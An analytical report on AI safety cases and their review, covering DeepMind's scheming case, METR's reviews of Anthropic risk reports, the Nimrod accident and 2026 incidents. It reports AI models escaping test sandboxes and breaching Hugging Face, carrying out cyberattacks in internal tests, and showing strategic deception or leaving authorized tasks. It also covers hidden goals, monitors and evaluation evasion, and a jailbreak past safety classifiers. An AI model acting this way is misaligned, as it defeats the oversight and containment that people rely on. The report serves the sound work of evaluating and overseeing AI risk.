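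The last counter-case is that DeepMind's safety case covers only the product. Evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next, the testing software may itself be unreliable, and managers under commercial pressure may overrule safety staff. A developer in aviation or nuclear power would have to provide evidence on all three points. The reviewers are mostly asking for information here, since Google may have such evidence but not have published it. Its absence from a research paper is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

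The reviewers don't argue in any of their counter-cases that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and they say explicitly that they did not try to show that severe harm would occur. Other evidence suggested that it probably wouldn't. Outside testers who tried an early version of the model in 2025 judged it not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm when it schemed. Someone who already thought severe harm from the model very unlikely has little reason to change their mind after reading the review, but should rely less on DeepMind's safety case to support that view.

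The reviewers also concede that the gaps reflect the state of the field. If a standard rejects every current AI safety case, sound or unsound, then rejection is no evidence that a particular case is unsound. The specific findings are more informative than the failing grade, because DeepMind could have avoided them by using eleven different awareness tests, citing sources that supported its threshold, and describing the oversight it was relying on.

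### A research paper or grounds for release?

DeepMind could answer much of this criticism by saying that it published a research paper, and that the reviewers judged it as if someone had used it to approve a product. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had. They praised DeepMind for publishing the paper, making the tests available to others, and being more explicit about its reasoning than most developers.

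The timing supports DeepMind's answer. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had failed to publish a safety report with Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite a promise it made at the White House in 2023. The safety case came out the following month, so outsiders could not have used it to judge the release, though DeepMind may have had a version of it earlier. In September 2025 Google called its thresholds for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and attached no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

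Google was also writing safety cases that supported decisions. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes an internal one about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the company's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. The case that outsiders could attack may therefore not have affected a release, while one that did stayed internal.

By November the answer had become less convincing. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google accepted that this might affect users, but concluded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked enough stealth and situational awareness. Google was now using the May paper's argument to explain why a worrying result about a released model was tolerable. But the original case covered only internal use,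 and the reviewers found no discussion of how external use would differ.

### Later models and the same tests

DeepMind expected its safety case to cover immediate successors for about four months. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think arrived within that time, in August 2025, and solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Google left out a fifth stealth test, which earlier models had already solved, and assumed that Deep Think would solve it too. On this evidence, DeepMind's prediction held. But Deep Think matched human performance on Strategic Rule Breaking and came close to it on Cover Your Tracks, one of the two tests that the reviewers found most useful. Deep Think still did poorly on most of the awareness tests, so the case was coming to depend more on those tests.

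Gemini 3 Pro, released after the four months were up, got the same totals of three out of eleven and one out of four. According to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in 2026, but Google published few details and judged the model too inconsistent to reach the threshold. Repeating the same tests shows how the models compare, but it can't resolve the objection that the tests are too narrow.

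On 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, Google formally added stealth and situational awareness to its safety framework. Once a model has enough of both that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control", the company will periodically assess the remaining risk and, if it finds the risk unacceptable, add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. These assessments will cover high-risk uses inside Google, which addresses part of the reviewers' complaint about internal use. Google requires a full safety case only at a higher level, when models can greatly speed up or automate AI research. It treats a model below all the thresholds as an acceptable risk without further argument, so failing tests of stealth and situational awareness can now help clear a model for release.

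## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The team that attacked Google DeepMind's safety case worked almost entirely from published documents, but Anthropic has let outside reviewers see more. Since October 2025 it has published risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It has also shown unpublished versions to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR has agreed in every review that the risk was low, but has not always accepted Anthropic's argument for this.

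Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described Anthropic's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for reports that the company's safety policy might later require. It covered sabotage that a model carries out on its own and that contributes to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might hide a flaw in Anthropic's code for a later model to exploit, or corrupt the training data of its successors. Anthropic now publishes a new edition every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition has 186 pages.

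A risk report has the claims, argument and evidence of a safety case, but its conclusion is a level of risk, such as "very low but not negligible". Somebody still has to decide whether that is low enough.

### What METR sees and what it rates

For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the full report, the version it planned to publish, and a draft of a critical review by its own staff. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also describes a checklist on which METR asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions that the argument depended on. METR interviewed key employees and asked follow-up questions, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

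Anthropic redacts parts of the public version. METR reads the redacted passages and tells the public how much Anthropic has hidden, whether its stated reasons are true, whether the secrecy is worth the loss of transparency, and whether any hidden passage matters to a disagreement between them. In the pilot, the only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was likely to be than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Anthropic added a summary at METR's request. Readers therefore know that METR found the hidden estimates reassuring, but they don't know what the estimates were.

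METR gives each major claim three ratings:

- **Adequacy of information:** whether Anthropic presents its evidence clearly, without gaps that it could easily fill.
- **Analytical rigour:** whether the reasoning supports the claim.
- **Agreement:** whether METR believes the claim, given the evidence in the report and from elsewhere.

A reviewer can find a report's information adequate and its reasoning poor, yet still agree with its conclusion. Suppose the owner of a lift argues that it is safe because it is painted green, and includes a photograph. The photograph is adequate evidence of the colour, but the colour doesn't show that the lift is safe. A reviewer who has inspected the cables might still agree that it is.

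### The pilot report

Anthropic's general claims about Opus 4 were that it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. METR agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two.

The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. If a model has to write out a complicated plan, monitors can read it. METR replied that simple misaligned reasoning might not need writing down, so Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of it "instinctively" without Anthropic's tests revealing it. METR still thought this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

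Several weaker parts of the argument did not affect the conclusion either. Anthropic had noted that users could easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules, and took this as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR considered this barely any evidence. Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people give weak models fewer opportunities. METR pointed out that such a model might be waiting for a more powerful successor.

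METR thought that Opus 4 might complete hour-long software tasks reliably if somebody paid for an elaborate setup, such as one that took a vote among 1,000 attempts. But it judged that even such a model would probably be far too weak to be a sabotage risk. This margin was so large that Anthropic could be right about the danger even if it was wrong about the details.

The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published review lists three and nine. Anthropic fixed some issues by revising the report and answered others in conversation. The drop in the counts is not exactly the number of issues resolved, because METR also found new ones along the way.

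### Claude Opus 4.6 and the value of a clean assessment

In early 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the second of which it received on 3 March. Anthropic no longer made a general claim that the model was unreliable at long tasks. It relied more on evidence about the model's goals, including an alignment assessment that combined simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal activity, monitoring of early use, and outside testing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* rates the four general claims as follows:

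| Anthropic's claim | Rigour | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained by current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own | Sufficient | Sufficient | Yes |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
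| Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's security and monitoring | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |

METR agreed that the assessment found nothing, but was uncertain whether it would have exposed bad goals. The result is evidence of good goals only to the extent that it would have. Suppose someone is 95% confident beforehand that the model has no dangerous goals. A clean result would reduce their doubt from 5% to 0.5% if the assessment had a 90% chance of exposing such goals, but only to 3.6% if the chance was 30%.

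METR had two main reasons to fear that the chance was low. It expected Opus 4.6 to recognize many of the scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how recognizing them affected its behaviour. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred that there might be more. The second reason is particularly useful because each known fault that an assessment missed is evidence of how well the assessment detects faults.

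Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would suggest that a model had dangerous goals. Without such a standard, Anthropic can treat each new example of cheating as compatible with its claim. METR also wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. For example, Anthropic might have predicted that the model would fail in all 50 attempts to set up an unauthorized copy of itself, even after training on similar tasks. Instead, Anthropic's main evidence of what the model could not do on its own was a small survey of employees, which METR did not trust to catch a dangerous new ability.

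Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some answers changed METR's ratings. One answer concerned a scan of Anthropic's training environments for any that reward power-seeking. The scan had failed on 4% of the environments. METR became less worried after learning that people had reviewed the unscanned environments and found nothing worse than in the rest.

Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessors on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. In another answer, Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but now thought it more likely that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

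METR found no issue serious enough to make it reject the conclusion, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

### What weeks without an incident can show

METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new displays of ability. This evidence came from outside Anthropic's argument, and how strongly it supports the conclusion depends on the danger being assessed.

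Weeks of public use in which no dangerous ability comes to light are fairly good evidence that the model isn't hiding one. Thousands of skilled users try to get as much as possible out of a new model, and anyone who got it to do something surprising would probably publicize it. Suppose a dangerous ability would come to light within those weeks 80% of the time. If none did, a person who was 90% confident that the model lacked one should now be about 98% confident.

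The same weeks are much weaker evidence about hidden goals. Most of the eight kinds of sabotage that Anthropic considered would go unnoticed at first. A flaw planted in February might do nothing until a later model used it, and a model that waits for a good opportunity will have an excellent record until then. If only 5% of models with dangerous goals would cause a visible incident within those weeks, the lack of one raises confidence that the model has no such goals from 90% to only 90.5%. The quiet weeks therefore support the claim about the model's limits far better than the claim that it could not deceive the assessment.

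This kind of evidence also came too late to inform the decision to release the model. METR could draw on it only because the model was already in use when METR reviewed it.

### The automated research section: right conclusion, inadequate evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed, but called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". From that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

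Much of the evidence was again a staff survey about using the model. METR criticized several things about it:

- **Too few people answered.** Suppose ten employees chosen at random all say that a model cannot do their job. Even if one in five of all employees thought it could, this would happen about 11% of the time.
- **The answer options were too coarse.** If employees can only choose between "could replace me" and "could not", a model can go from doing a tenth of the job to doing half of it without changing anybody's answer.
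- **The framing was poor, and people judge such things badly.** METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.
- **Anthropic miscounted.** It treated one missing response as a "no".

The miscount probably barely changed the totals, but the person who skipped the question may have been the one who found it hardest to answer no. Even a perfect survey would not have fixed the larger argument, because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research long before it could do all of it.

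METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. Similarly, the argument about the collider in New York State was flawed, but a corrected calculation also found a tiny risk.

METR's agreement may be enough for someone deciding whether people should keep using Opus 4.6. But Anthropic will want to use much the same argument for its next model, when nobody will yet have METR's test results or months of public use for that model. If the flawed argument then leads to a false conclusion, the written argument will look the same. This is a good reason to publish separate ratings for rigour and agreement, because a reader who saw only "METR agrees" would learn nothing about the next model.

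Anthropic planned changes to the section, and METR also reviewed the new version. In its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had fixed many of the pilot's problems by explaining itself better, but a lack of good evidence is harder to fix by editing, because that takes a better survey or test.

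### The August 2026 report: misalignment

By August, Anthropic had developed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and its staff were heavily using the more capable one, which the report calls Model 2. The report describes Model 2 as noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. The public had never used Model 2, so a lack of public incidents provided no outside evidence about it.

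Anthropic also raised its own estimate of the risk that a model inside an organization would interfere with that organization's systems or decisions, from "very low" in February to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic did so because three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

The report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic sets out the misalignment argument more formally than the other two. One of that argument's eight main claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that Anthropic has not overlooked an important route to disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating this kind of assumption openly so that a reviewer can challenge it.

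Anthropic also judges it "very unlikely" that the models have a severe, pervasive fault that nobody has noticed. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, the way it trained these models, and the results of the alignment assessment. Anthropic says each reason alone makes such a fault only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

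Four moderate reasons can together make a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds, and each reason cuts the odds of a hidden fault by a factor of four. Four independent reasons would lower the probability of a fault to 1 in 257. If the same kinds of fault could escape all four, the reasons together might cut the odds no more than one would alone, leaving the probability at 1 in 5. These four probably overlap, since much of what Anthropic knows about earlier models comes from similar assessments.

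METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight" because they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

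Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions. An unused veto does not by itself make a favourable review less convincing, since the review would have appeared with or without the veto. But when no review appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the company suppressed a bad one. They also cannot tell whether reviewers softened a criticism that they expected the company to block.

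### The August 2026 report: automated research

METR examined the automated research section much more thoroughly. Over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it analysed internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress, and had concluded in August that its models had not reached it, though with less confidence than before.

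In *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

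METR's estimate came partly from Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. An outsider who saw only the public models' scores could reasonably have believed the pace had hardly changed.

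Whether 1.9 counts as a doubling depends on how much of the speed-up is due to AI and what the pace is compared with. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If only AI's share counts towards the threshold, the figure is about 1.7. But Anthropic's definition compares the pace with that of research without AI's help, and AI may already have been helping Anthropic before October 2025. If so, the figure is higher than 1.9. METR also had data up to October, while Anthropic's claim was about models from July. "Plausible" seems the right word for July. For November, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that the threshold appeared already to have been crossed.

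The investigation also gave a reason to distrust staff surveys. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. As a measure of the company's progress, that figure was too high by a factor of six. Faster individual work need not speed up the whole company to the same extent, because some research has to wait for experiments to finish.

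METR could agree that the risk was low and still doubt Anthropic's answer about the threshold, because the threshold is meant to give an early warning while the risk is still low. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. If Anthropic recognizes months late that it has reached the threshold, those protections may also be months late.

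### Redactions and Anthropic's reply

METR had more access for this review than for any earlier one, but readers can check less of it. In March, METR wrote that Anthropic's redactions had little influence on its conclusions. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

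In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of the pace of progress and where it stood against its safety policy.

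The argument about a roadmap is serious, because a company that wants AI development to slow down should not teach its rivals to speed up. But it also means that the most important evidence about AI speeding up AI research will often be the hardest to publish. Outsiders then need another reason to trust the reviewer, such as a record of finding problems that a company had missed or would have preferred to hide. METR's finding about the threshold helps, because it contradicted Anthropic shortly before the company's planned public offering.

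thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had at first been sceptical about the reports but came to value them, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. He added the condition that it was not leaving out the worst, and an outside reviewer with good access is one of the few ways to find out.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, separate from the reviews of the August report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work and instead wants outsiders to understand its systems almost as well as it does. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of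 Anthropic's own risk assessors.

These evaluators can publish without Anthropic's prior approval. Anthropic can redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built. Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company has no veto. Anthropic had held a veto over the review published five days later, whose authors had begun work under the older terms.

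The change came after hard bargaining. In September, Anthropic's chief executive promised that evaluators could publish "without editorial control". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that embedded staff might take secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It still reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluation firms, which makes it harder for them to build a record of independent work.

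Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR takes no payment for its reviews but accepts valuable free access to the companies' models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme financed by a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. The charity's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and helped write the pilot report.

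These ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor. They do not show that METR's findings are wrong, and its published criticisms are more detailed than one would expect from a reviewer trying to please a friend. But friendly reviewers may also go wrong by sharing the assumptions of the people they review, and the published criticisms cannot rule that out.

The team's small size is a more practical problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomes the access but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

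A small team can detect a widespread habit, such as ignoring alerts from monitors, but it will usually miss a single serious incident unless somebody tells the reviewers where to look. Suppose six people can read 5% of the relevant documents, chosen at random. If signs of a problem appear in 50 documents, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one. If the only sign is in a single document, their chance is 5%. Finding a single incident therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic's employees feel free to point the team to it.

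Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. If Anthropic ended it, the evaluators could still publish what they had already found, but they would learn nothing about the next model.

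## Safety claims that were accepted and then refuted

METR and the team that attacked Google DeepMind's case found gaps in arguments, but neither showed that a model was dangerous. Sometimes, though, an event shows that an accepted safety claim was false. People can then ask which premise failed, whether anyone had doubted it, and whether a harder attack would have found the problem beforehand.

The RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a complete safety case, but the AI examples from 2026 were only safety claims. Anthropic stated that a model was safe for general use, and OpenAI believed that its test environments were isolated.

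### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had already produced a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to find out what had gone wrong, and he reported his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009).

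The safety case depended on BAE Systems having found the important hazards and shown that they were under control, but the company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The company had therefore already recorded many of the reasons to doubt its case without resolving them. The case also missed the key dangers.

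Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 among the main causes of the accident, so the Nimrod had flown with all three for at most 17 years. If a fleet in this condition lost an aircraft to fire once every 50 years on average, it would still have about a 71% chance of getting through 17 years without a loss. The Nimrod's record also included earlier incidents that should have served as a warning.

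Even a moderately harder attempt to refute the safety case would very probably have found the problem. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* argues that a suitable assessment would have identified the risks that various modifications had introduced, including the one for air-to-air refuelling. Under Assurance 2.0, any one of the unresolved hazards would have blocked the top claim. Having an independent adviser did not help, which is a reason to check what a reviewer did as well as whether there was one.

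Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it was the best opportunity to prevent the accident, but was missed. The operator in Wilkinson's example discovered that shutdown valves were missing while preparing a safety case, but the people who prepared the Nimrod's treated it as paperwork. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared preparing a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists faults that he found in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language, too little focus on the major hazards, and routine outsourcing to consultants.

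The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010. One of the four it rejected, according to a presentation by the UK MAA (2014), was to rename safety cases "risk cases". The new name might have made it a little harder for authors to start by assuming that the aircraft was safe, though it would not have resolved any open hazards.

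### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, calling it a model "that we've made safe for general use". It also gave the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations as Mythos 5. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so the claim that Fable 5 was safe depended on its safeguards. The most important were classifiers, separate AI systems that detect certain requests, including those for help with hacking, and pass them to a weaker model.

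Before the release, testers had spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts. These attempts produced two jailbreaks that worked for one task, but no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. An automated attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. AISI did not find a universal jailbreak either, but made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

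Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify security flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic considered this a minor finding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models had found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. In its view, the Amazon researchers had got into this margin but had not reached anything dangerous.

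Whether the Amazon report refuted Anthropic's claim depends on what the claim was:

| Possible version of the claim | Did the Amazon report refute it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can get round Fable 5's safeguards | Yes, but Anthropic had said at launch that perfect protection was probably impossible |
| Nobody has found a universal jailbreak | No |
| Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than models already on the market | No, since weaker models could do everything in the report |
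| Fable 5 is safe for general use | Unclear, because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak would have to be to count against this |

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that what the Amazon researchers obtained was not dangerous, but weaker evidence that nobody could have obtained something worse by the same method. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. If those safeguards were easy to bypass, a government could reasonably worry about the safeguarded version too.

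Anthropic objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), arguing that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. This objection also has merit, because a safety claim that no existing model could satisfy would not help anyone tell safer models from more dangerous ones.

Anthropic and its partners have since begun to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic and the government had agreed before the release on such a scale and on the score that would justify a recall, they could have settled whether the Amazon report refuted the claim. A company that writes the scale afterwards can choose one that makes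 its own model's jailbreak look minor. There is less reason to suspect Anthropic of this because it had predicted narrow jailbreaks.

More testing before release might have found the Amazon researchers' method, since they found it within three days of release. But testers had already found two narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The dispute was mainly about how much such a discovery mattered, and testing harder could not have settled that.

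The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic therefore also relies on monitoring to catch people who keep trying, and thinks the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it is weak evidence that the classifier would block a new one.

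Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that, as conditions of the return, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. The episode affected other companies too. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI, at the government's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners.

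### OpenAI's isolated test environments

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills in a sandbox that is supposed to have no route to the outside. In July 2026, models in one of these tests reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also hacked four other services, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI believed the sandbox would hold, so other precautions seemed unnecessary. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI intended them to stay inside the sandbox. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also did not have its monitors for misaligned behaviour switched on during the tests. The whole safety argument therefore failed because one premise, that the sandbox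 would hold, was false. A monitor that caught nine in ten escapes would have reduced the chance of an unnoticed escape to a tenth of what it was.

There had been reasons for doubt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment.

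Experience with older models was a poor guide, as the Nimrod's 30 years in service had been. OpenAI found that its previous models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. The older models had hardly tested the sandbox, so its record with them was almost no evidence that it would hold a model that tried to leave.

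OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Meanwhile, it strengthened its research environments, had red teams attack them and expanded monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, and that monitoring a model added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for caution besides the break-in: early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

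On 20 September, another model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. The red teams had either missed the weakness or done their work before it appeared. OpenAI paused its most advanced training again, until 1 October, and had teams of its best hacking models attack the research environments. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying that these agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. But they did find previously unknown flaws, and Business Standard reports weaknesses in almost every service through which a model could still have gained limited internet access. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several more.

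So it seems very likely that an equally hard attack on the sandbox before July would have exposed weaknesses in it. OpenAI had models capable of such an attack, since its own models escaped it. OpenAI now includes such attacks in the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

Isolation can also fail without any attack. OpenAI describes a test by the security company Irregular in which somebody had connected the test environment to the internet by mistake. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. A simple check of the connection would have caught this mistake, which red-teaming the model's intentions would have missed.

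### Replaying the July records

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws the lesson that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now claims only that a model is unlikely to escape containment and that somebody will notice in time if it does.

To test the second half of this claim, OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on the records from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Under OpenAI's August rules, responders should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false. A pause at that point would have come more than a day before the breach. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents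 breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes responders could have stopped the agents before they reached outside services.

The replay was not a severe test. OpenAI expanded the system because of the July incident, so it would have been surprising if the expanded system had failed to detect that incident. The recorded agents also could not react to being monitored, whereas live agents might hide what they were doing.

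The September escape was a better test because nobody had used it to design the monitors. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. This is the kind of success that Lakatos wanted from a revised theory. But one detection in one known escape is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%, at 95% confidence. The count is also biased, because an escape that the monitors missed might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI seems to accept that there may be gaps. Diario TI reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its first set of detectors classifies as harmless for a closer look, because it is still finding out whether the detectors can recognize unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

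### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. A claim that it was ready for users would have been false by OpenAI's own standards, and the company found this out before the model could harm users.

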